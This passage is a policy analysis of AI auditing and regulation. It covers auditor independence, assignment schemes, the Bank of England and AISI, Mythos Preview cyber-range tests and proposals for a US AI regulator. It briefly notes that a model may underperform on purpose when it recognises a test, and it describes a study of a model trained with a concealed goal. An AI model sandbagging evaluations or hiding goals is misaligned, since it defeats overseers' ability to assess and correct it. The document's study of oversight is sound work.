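| Developer picks and pays; 5% chance of exposure | $850,000 | $250,000 | Lax, by $600,000 |
| Third party assigns and pays; 5% chance | $100,000 | $250,000 | Strict, by $150,000 |
| Third party assigns and pays; 1% chance | $100,000 | $50,000 | Lax, by $50,000 |

With these figures, a regulator like the PCAOB would need to raise the chance of exposure above 17% to make strictness pay without changing the auditor's fees. With assignment, anything above 2% would be enough. But the last row shows that assignment fails if nobody checks the work, because the auditor can keep the fee and do very little.

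Many auditors would report a fault even if doing so were against their interests, and a reputation for strictness can benefit them if customers or insurers notice it. But even a nonprofit that refuses fees can lose access to the systems it audits.

### Evidence from bonds and factories

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, originally sold their ratings to investors. In the 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from two agencies that switched at different times. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose mainly for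 bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality.

By the 2000s, banks were bundling home loans into complicated securities and could approach several rating agencies before deciding which to hire. A few banks supplied much of the work, so losing one hurt an agency's business. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Incentives contributed to this, but the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. AI auditors could have both problems, and changing how they are assigned would not correct a bad method.

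In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate these securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up an assignment system. Assignment takes business away from established firms, so an AI version could face the same kind of opposition.

The best evidence for assignment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 factories. They left about half under the existing rules and chose the rest at random for a new system with several changes:

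- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- An independent team repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing rules, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories they audited responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. This was modest compared with the differences between factories, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

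The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. It does show that the whole package can work in a market where false reports had been normal. The experiment did not test random assignment without the repeat measurements, so a scheme that copies only the assignment would be relying on an untested design.

### The clearinghouse

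In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a similar remedy for AI. They ask Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would also help new auditing firms, which could get work without already knowing the developers.

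The plan's greatest weakness is that it is voluntary, so a developer that disliked strict auditors could leave. Each auditor would lose much less than it does now. If ten auditors shared the clearinghouse's work equally, each would lose a tenth of the $750,000 in the illustration, and being strict would still be in its financial interest. But the clearinghouse would lose the whole fee and might quietly encourage its auditors to be more accommodating. A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would remove that incentive.

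The clearinghouse would also need protection from the government. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect federal agencies to become more partisan after recent Supreme Court decisions, and they want Congress to ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors. The PCAOB's experience suggests that making a body private does not protect it enough if officials can replace its leaders and cut its budget. The clearinghouse could assign auditors to companies by public lottery, so that no official could steer a lenient one towards a favoured company.

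The lottery could not include everyone, because an expert in biological weapons may know little about computer security, and in some fields only two or three teams may be good enough. Sending the same few teams to rival developers also increases the risk that one company's secrets will reach another.

A private fund could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests pooling money under independent management, which would also ease antitrust concerns. The fund would pay only assessors with a track record in red-teaming and good security of their own. This would make assessors less reliant on any one developer, but their reliance on the industry as a whole would depend on who else contributed.

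Either scheme could also do harm if its standards were weak. A developer could defend an unsafe model by citing approval from an accredited auditor it had not chosen. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

### Rechecking an AI evaluation

The Gujarat researchers could catch false readings because pollution is relatively easy to remeasure. The law set a limit in fixed units, and a second team could test the same chimney with standard equipment. Emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings may differ, but an auditor whose figures always fall just under the limit is probably lying.

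AI evaluations have few agreed limits, and their results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill. If one team gets a model to help with a cyberattack and another does not, the second team may have been lazy, or the first may have found a trick that few people would think of. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests. A model may perform worse on purpose if it recognises a test. A second team can repeat an evaluation only if the developer gives it the same version of the model and the same access.

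Even a result that other teams can reproduce may not apply outside the test settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that ensuring it does is very difficult. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that testing whole systems, or several AI agents together, adds more sources of variation.

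The PCAOB model offers a partial answer, since its inspectors read the auditor's files rather than audit the company again. An AI inspector could check whether the auditor ran the tests it described, saved the full transcripts and drew conclusions that followed from them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors record their methods and success criteria before seeing the results, and that a separate team with equivalent access sometimes repeat an audit. Checking files costs less than repeating an audit, but it is open to Christina Ho's complaint about paperwork, since a complete file can describe a poor test.

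A regulator could use outside records to find hidden training runs. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which reviews evidence on audits, notes that people are far more likely to pay their taxes when employers and banks report their income to the authorities. Companies that rent out computing power could similarly report very large jobs, although this would miss developers that run their own data centres.

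A regulator could also test auditors by giving them a model whose faults it already knows. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model from outside, did not. If an accredited auditor repeatedly missed planted faults that others found with the same access, the regulator would have a reason to withdraw its accreditation before a real fault did any damage.

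## How AI safety mandates differ from financial stability mandates

Any rule owner's mandate, meaning its official objective and the limits on what it may do, narrows what it looks for. The PCAOB exists to protect investors, so its inspectors have no reason to ask whether a company's products are dangerous. Central banks look after financial stability, the financial system's ability to keep providing vital services, such as payments and credit, under stress. AI testing institutes look for dangerous abilities and behaviour in models.

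In 2026, AI safety and financial stability bodies considered the same evidence. AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could take over a simulated company network. The Bank of England used the results to ask whether British banks could keep running while they repaired a large number of software flaws.

### What each body is for

British law makes the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee responsible for removing or reducing systemic risks, with a view to "protecting and enhancing the resilience of the UK financial system". A risk is systemic if it threatens the system as a whole and not just one firm. The committee must also support the government's economic policy where it can. The law does not authorise measures that the committee thinks would significantly harm the financial sector's contribution to long-term growth.

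AISI has no statute, so the government sets its mission. At its launch in 2023, that mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The institute now says its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. Under either description, AISI has done its job once it has found and explained a danger. The FPC would fail at its job if it only found and explained dangers, because it can also direct financial regulators to use certain powers and recommend action to others, including the Treasury.

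| | Financial stability (Bank of England) | AI safety (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep the financial system resilient | Understand what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm |
| Who is protected | Households and businesses that rely on UK finance | The public, in Britain and elsewhere |
| What is tested | Financial firms, their defences and their ability to recover | Models and their safeguards |
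| What counts as failure | A vital service stops for too long | A model has a dangerous ability, or its safeguards give way |
| Legal hold over the tested party | Regulators can demand information from financial firms and enforce rules | None |
| Disclosure | Findings about the whole system and individual banks' capital stress-test results; individual firms' cyber-test results stay secret | Results on named models, by choice |
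| Time scale | Reports twice a year; new legal regimes take years | Weeks around a model's release |

The Bank and AISI differ most on what counts as failure. Financial regulators assume that some attacks will succeed, and ask how soon service will be restored. In a 2022 stress test, for example, the Bank explored whether firms hit by a cyberattack could still complete payments by the end of the day on which they were due. AISI has no such deadline, and a recovery time would make little sense for some of the harms it studies, because a virus can't be recalled after its release in the way that a bank's accounts can be restored from a backup.

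### Ten attempts at a company network

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to approved partners. AISI found that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test single skills, but a real attack on a company requires many steps across several computers.

AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart:

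| Version | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 3 of 10 attempts; on average 22 of 32 steps | Not solved |
| Newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The May figures come from an AISI post that ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes.

Luck can strongly affect results from only ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate on The Last Ones runs from about 7% to 65% for the first version and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one. Because these intervals overlap so much, the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress by itself. Cooling Tower is better evidence, since no model had solved it before. A single success matters a great deal for AISI's purposes because it shows that the ability exists, and a real attacker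 can try more than ten times.

The simulated networks were small and had no defenders. A company's security staff might notice an intruder long before step 32. AISI was already building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

### What the Bank did with the results

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which sets out the FPC's views, repeats this caution. The committee accepted that the tests do not show that a model can reliably break into a well-defended bank. It argued that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how much further models improve, how fast criminals get hold of them, and how quickly firms adapt. AISI can measure much of the first and some of the second, but testing models cannot establish how quickly banks will adapt.

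The committee's most original point concerns patching, which means installing fixes for software flaws. Defenders can use frontier models too, and they had been finding flaws quickly. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them, or roughly 7%, to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

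All of this makes software safer in the long run, but each fix can break something. Suppose one fix in every 1,000 causes an outage, and a bank goes from 100 fixes a year to 2,000. The bank can then expect an outage every six months instead of every ten years. These figures are invented, but they show how a model could disrupt banking even if no criminal used it. Rushing increases the risk because staff have less time to check each fix before it goes live.

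The FPC expects more patching in all three of its scenarios, and more errors as a result. In the best scenario, defenders stay ahead but come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their security. In the middle one, the largest banks cope, but a smaller supplier that many of them share is hacked or shuts down as a precaution, and several banks lose a service at once. In the worst, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows quickly. Attackers exploit the same weakness at several firms, suppliers cannot help all their customers at the same time, and the disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement.

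Firms are beginning to let AI agents start and carry out payments, which creates a problem even without hacking. A model's output can vary from one run to the next, but a payment system has to produce a clear and legally certain result every time. If an agent pays the wrong person, someone has to decide who authorised the payment, who bears the loss, and where the money comes from during the dispute.

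The committee ended up with questions about recovery, such as whether a bank should be able to rebuild its computers from nothing in an isolated environment, and whether it should have a stand-in facility that can provide a minimum service. Banks would still have to answer these questions if Anthropic withdrew Mythos, since other models have similar abilities.

### Biological weapons and popular models

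The FPC sorts the risks from AI in finance into four groups: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, failures at AI suppliers, and cyberattacks from outside. The risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon fits none of them. An engineered pandemic would damage the financial system. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors' rush for cash put financial markets under severe strain. But the committee's job in a pandemic is to make sure banks and markets can absorb the shock. AISI tests whether a chatbot can help someone grow a pathogen, and the committee has no reason to do the same.

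The opposite gap occurs when many banks rely on one good model. Suppose ten banks each use an AI system to screen payments, and any one system breaks down on 1% of days. If the banks use ten unrelated systems, the chance that at least half of them break down on the same day is about one in 41 million. If all ten banks use the same system, that chance is one in 100. An evaluator who tested the shared system would find it as reliable as each of the ten unrelated systems, and might reasonably approve it.

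The banks can cause trouble together even if the model never breaks down. If bad news leads each bank's AI agent to recommend selling the same bonds, that may be sensible advice for any one bank, but the price collapses if they all follow it at once. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the FPC examined in November what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, and was concerned about market volatility and firms running short of cash. The July report found that trading firms were still using the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and other low-risk work, so this danger lies mostly in the future.

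UK financial firms already commonly depend on outside suppliers for AI. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure does not show how many firms share a supplier, which is what a central bank most needs to know.

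AISI could study these group effects, and its mission does not exclude them. The Bank already works with AISI on the risks from AI agents. But when AISI receives one model from one developer, it cannot tell which banks will use the model or for what, while financial supervisors can ask the banks.

### Who can refuse, and who gets to know

A British bank cannot refuse information to its supervisor, but an AI developer can withhold a model from AISI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. AISI's director said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

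Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British ministers lobbied against this, and in October they announced that AISI would again see models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said of the arrangement that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

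The Bank of England could not have helped, because its powers cover only financial firms and a few of their suppliers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among them.

AISI is more open about cyber tests than the Bank of England. It published the number of attempts for each version of Mythos Preview, so anyone can work out how uncertain the results are. The Bank has published individual banks' results from its capital stress tests, which measure whether they could absorb heavy losses, but it keeps their cyber results confidential. When Members of Parliament asked the Bank about AI and cybersecurity in June, the governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), gave only an overall assessment in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, and said that some of what he knew about individual firms was supervisory information he could not disclose.

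Secrecy about cyber tests fits the Bank's financial stability mandate. If the Bank announced that a lender had failed one, criminals would know where to attack and customers might withdraw their money, which could cause the instability the Bank is supposed to prevent. A published test of an AI model works more like a product warning, since customers who read it can switch to another model or add their own safeguards. AISI doesn't have to worry about causing a bank run when it publishes a poor result for a developer such as Anthropic, though it has reasons to withhold some details, such as an attack method that still works.

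The two also work at different speeds. AISI tested a second version of Mythos Preview within about a month of the first, while the FPC publishes its main report every six months. Parliament created a regime for critical technology suppliers in 2023, but regulators did not start overseeing any company under it until July 2026. The Bank can move faster when it needs no new powers, as it did in May 2026.

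### What financial authorities are doing about AI

On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). They told firms to make sure their boards understand the risk, to fix more flaws and fix them faster, to check their suppliers and open-source software, and to consider automated defences fast enough to match an AI attacker. According to a footnote on the FCA's website, the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations.

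In July the Bank of England set up a forum where the most important British banks and market infrastructures, such as clearing houses, share their experience of using frontier AI for defence. The FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) does not list AISI as a member, which seems a missed opportunity. The forum will publish its main findings, again without adding to firms' duties.

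The Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs, coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries. It followed on 15 October with 12 "sound practices". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) summarises them in two groups, one on how a financial institution governs AI across the organisation and the other on the risks of a particular system from development to deployment. Institutions can adapt the practices to their size and risks, so two banks could both claim to follow them while doing quite different things.

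The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted more. In a report on AI in financial services, it said that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. A stress test starts by assuming a disaster and asks who would survive it, whereas a red team tries to cause one. The Bank's reply came on 1 April from Sarah Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the suggestion that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and described three pieces of work:

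- scenarios for how investment in AI might affect the economy and markets, to inform the Bank's wider stress tests
- AI scenarios for cyber and operational tests of the financial sector
- simulations, with foreign counterparts, of whether AI agents that trade in markets would copy one another

She did not promise a separate AI stress test or give a date for one. The committee's concern was reasonable, because a general programme of scenarios is easier to postpone than a named test with a deadline. By July the Bank was more specific. Bailey wrote that the FPC's cyber stress tests should give more weight to simultaneous failures at several firms and to disruption that spreads through shared suppliers. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, reported that the Bank was also considering AI scenarios for CBEST, its red-team scheme for the most important firms, and for STAR-FS, a similar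 scheme.

All these measures are aimed at companies that use AI or might be attacked by someone who does, and they place no duty on the companies that build the models. Breeden has begun to doubt whether existing rules are enough even for companies that use AI. At the end of June she signalled for the first time that AI agents might need their own rules, because the current frameworks were not designed for them and a human cannot realistically approve everything an agent does (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026).

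The FPC has also moved closer to AISI's concerns. It noted in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

### Where the mandates meet in law

Article 74(6) of the EU's AI Act puts the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services under the firms' national supervisors. The main examples are programs that judge whether a person can repay a loan and programs that price life or health insurance. A member state may choose a different authority if it ensures coordination. If a bank belongs to the euro area's supervisory system, the national authority must report to the European Central Bank (ECB) anything that could matter to the ECB's supervisory work.

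The article gives a financial supervisor a job unlike its usual one, because under the AI Act it must consider harm to applicants. A lending program can be good for a bank's finances and still refuse people because of where they were born. The AI Office, rather than the supervisor, is responsible for checking whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. The main duties for these lending and insurance systems start only in December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well supervisors will handle them. Britain has no comparable article because it has no AI-specific law and leaves AI to each sector's regulators.

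The two mandates also overlap on critical suppliers, because DORA lets three EU financial authorities jointly name technology companies as critical and supervise them directly. In November 2025 they named 19, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The authorities can inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores a serious risk, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its services.

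In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, generally on the regulators' recommendation. Section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives it this power, as Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) explains. The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA then oversee these suppliers together, and can demand information from them and make rules for them.

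The Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be on the British list by the end of 2026. Of these, only the cloud providers were added, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle coming under oversight on 13 July. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

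Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the British list or the EU's 2025 list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build AI models, but the authorities listed them as suppliers of computing services. British oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on, not the rest of a company's business, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. It would cover Google's models only if the regulators decided that the financial system depended on them.

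Breeden's April letter confirms that the Treasury could designate an AI company. The test is whether the failure or disruption of the company's service would threaten financial stability, so a dangerous model that no bank uses could not qualify. Even after designation, the regulators could examine only the resilience of the service to British financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They could therefore ask Anthropic how long Claude might be unavailable, but not what information it can provide about anthrax.

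A German bank might decide on loans using a program built on a frontier model that runs in a cloud data centre. The national financial supervisor watches the lending program, the AI Office watches the model, and the three EU authorities watch the cloud company if it is on their list. If the program starts to reject good customers because the developer has updated the model, each authority will see part of the problem. The financial supervisor will probably hear of the problem first, but it has no power over the developer.

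### Could a central bank own the rules beyond finance?

Central banks have much of what an owner of AI red-team rules would need. They have learned through CBEST and TIBER-EU how to oversee dangerous tests without carrying them out. Firms are used to obeying central banks, which are also more independent of ministers than AISI is. The Treasury official who attends the FPC's meetings, for instance, has no vote.

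The law is the first obstacle to having the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) set red-teaming rules for AI. Parliament made the FPC responsible for the financial system, and a rule requiring developers to test whether their models can help build biological weapons would be hard to defend in court as a measure to protect banks. Parliament could widen the remit, but that would give the Bank a new mandate, and Parliament would have to explain why the Bank suits it better than a body set up for the purpose.

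The Bank also gets most of its knowledge of frontier models from others. Its July report relies on AISI for the cyber tests and on METR for the length of tasks that models can complete. Bailey describes cyber resilience in finance as a responsibility shared by regulators, government and security agencies, and says the Bank is fortunate to have access to AISI's expertise. The Bank could hire its own specialists, but it would be competing with AISI for them.

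A central bank would also have an unusually direct conflict of interest. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) has warned that a loss of faith in AI companies' prospects could set off a fall in share prices, which investors' heavy borrowing might make worse. If the Bank could delay a flagship model for failing a red-team test, the delay might set off that fall. Central banks do take decisions that hurt markets, such as closing a failing lender, but they do so to protect financial stability. Here the duty to enforce AI safety would conflict with the duty to protect stability, and officials trained in the second would be tempted to treat the test result as less serious than it was.

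Overseeing AI safety would also make the Bank's other work harder. Governments let central banks set interest rates without political interference partly because the task is narrow. A governor who also decided which AI models were safe enough to use would attract lobbying from some of the world's richest companies, and probably from the White House, which has already shown it is willing to intervene over AISI.

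Within finance, the Bank of England could go further than it has. If banks came to depend on a model as heavily as they do on the cloud, the Treasury could designate its developer, and the regulators could then write rules for testing how well the service withstands attacks and outages. Anthropic turned AISI away in September, but a designated developer could not simply turn away these regulators.

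## Which body should own which task

None of the six cases offers a complete model for AI. The table compares them on the eight tasks, with bold marking where nobody is responsible for a task. The last column shows how the PCAOB oversees audits of company accounts, because AI has no equivalent yet.

| Task | EU bank tests | EU AI Act (most capable models) | AISI and CAISSI | Planned Standards Authority | Illinois and California | PCAOB |
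|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | EU law; central banks write the handbook | Outside experts wrote the Code; developers set their own risk limits | Each institute, for its own tests | The Authority | **Nobody** writes a common test method | PCAOB, with SEC approval |
| Decide who undergoes a test, and when | The authority | The Act and the Code; developers apply the exceptions | Developers, except for openly released models | Members | Illinois: the statute. California: **nobody** | Federal law |
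| Admit testers | The authority | The developer | The institutes use their own staff | The Authority | California: a state agency. Illinois: **nobody** | PCAOB |
| Choose the tester | The bank, subject to a veto | The developer | The institutes test | Undecided | The developer | The company's independent directors |
| Pay | The bank | The developer supplies computing power; the Code is silent on fees | Taxpayers | Members | The developer | The company |
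| Secure access | The authority | The Commission | **Nobody** | **Nobody**, beyond the members' contract | Illinois: the statute. California: **nobody** | PCAOB, for auditors' files |
| Receive the results | The authority | The AI Office | The institutes | Undecided | Illinois: officials and the public, after redactions. California: the client | Investors; PCAOB reads a sample of files |
| Act on them | Supervisors follow up the repairs | The Commission, which can block a model | **Nobody** | The Authority, by withdrawing a certificate | Illinois: the attorney general, over broken promises. California: **nobody** | PCAOB, against auditors only |

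When private testers do the work, the tested company or its directors usually choose them. Banks and listed companies also pay their testers, which can distort results, as the history of bond ratings shows. But officials check the testers' work for both banks and listed companies, and no AI scheme yet has officials do this routinely.

Access depends on legislation. Where a scheme rests on agreement alone, a developer can refuse to hand over a model.

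No case combines a common test protocol, like the central banks', with the power to stop a product, like the European Commission's.

In 2026, American officials had the power to restrict AI models but no clear rules for using it. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that the country had no clear answer to who should make such a decision, what evidence should trigger it, or how the public would know it was justified.

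### An agency that can block a release

That same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block an unsafe model or reverse its release.

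The case for a public agency is that some harms are irreversible, so a test is of little use if the developer may ignore the result. Only a public authority can lawfully forbid a company from releasing its product.

Amodei leaves open whether the agency would test models itself or authorise private organisations to do so. He also wants protection against political favouritism, and the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside his essay offers several options. One would let the agency act only if:

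- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe

Under this option, officials could not block a model based on their own view of its risk. If neither the developer nor the evaluator reported a serious danger, the agency could act only on a fault in the process. The evaluator would then hold much of the power over release, so who chose the evaluator would matter a great deal.

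Anthropic has reason to fear an agency with wide discretion. In February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's models. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* attributes that decision to political hostility. A hostile government could do the company more harm through an agency that could block any release.

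A draft bill that Anthropic later shared privately with lawmakers would limit the government much more. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays a Politico report, the government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop it, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft by its own order.

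thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, calling Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable". He found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns but better on auditors' access to information. He thought weaker government powers might make sense to someone who did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft, including the sections that override state laws.

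Members of Congress have since proposed stronger bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who tests | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast a model's abilities may grow |
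| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | A developer needs approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |

An agency also needs a rule for what happens when it doesn't finish an evaluation on time. Under a plan from OpenAI, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. CAISI has a small staff, so in a busy month a dangerous model could be released before its evaluation was finished. If developers had to wait instead, the agency's staff shortage would delay their releases and create strong pressure for quick approval.

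### Three ways to share the work

Hassabis proposes a self-regulator funded by industry and working under federal oversight. In The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, he says an ordinary agency "would not be able to move fast enough, or have the right resources". CAISSI's budget supports his point about resources.

Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA would not work without securities law and the SEC. They also cite Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing.

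An AI version of FINRA would need a supervisor that could recognise a weak test. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that a plan Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop would have made the new body answer to the SEC. The SEC knows how to supervise FINRA, but it has no particular knowledge of biological weapons or deceptive models.

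Several competing **licensed private verifiers** may find faults that one government team would miss, but developers may hire the most lenient one. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its framework and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators, then assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

The government needs a body with enough expertise to do the rating. According to LawAI, a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give that job to CAISI, place the centre outside NIST and fund it at $100 million a year. That is ten times its present budget. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that verifiers would need a licence, but developers would not need approval before a release.

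Financial, medical and transport regulators already have legal powers and know what a failure would do in their industries. They could share one technical institute that tests each model and sends every regulator the results, so that none of them would need to hire its own AI specialists. The Bank of England already uses AISI's work this way.

No sector regulator is responsible for dangers such as biological weapons. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe reliance on laws written for other purposes as "regulatory debt", since each improvised fix makes the next one harder. They want a new expert agency that would also cover competition and data protection. Such an agency would close more gaps, but a law broad enough to create it would probably take longer to pass.

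These arrangements can coexist. A sector regulator could control how banks use a model, another agency could decide whether the developer may release it, and private verifiers could supply evidence to both.

### Separate money for separate jobs

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes separating three functions within a new oversight body from the start. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the proposal on 23 July 2026. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

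Under the proposal, AI companies would not fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. They would instead pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that develops AI benchmarks, so that different evaluators could produce comparable results. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. One suggested pairing is RAND, which has long experience of classified research, and a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

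It is less clear about who would pay for the evaluations. It calls for multiyear commitments of money and access from developers, which implies that they would contribute. That would still leave a conflict of interest in the most sensitive function unless a separate fund held the money and a developer could not reduce its payment after a bad result.

Nguyen and colleagues organise their case around five unresolved questions.

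A board with a majority of public governors, like FINRA's, may still lose its independence because those governors' interests may change over time, which the proposal calls "composition drift". Separate funding helps because a board friendly to developers could not use their money to write easier specifications. But it does not protect the body from whoever provides that funding, as the PCAOB's recent budget cut shows.

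**National security.** Unlike a FINRA examination, an AI evaluation may produce a national secret, such as a new method of attack. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Under the proposal, ratings would be published, confidential findings would go to the developer, and the details of dangerous abilities would be classified. A small group with security clearances could tell evaluators about real threats without writing the tests. The body should set these limits before its first alarming result, because officials will then be tempted to classify everything.

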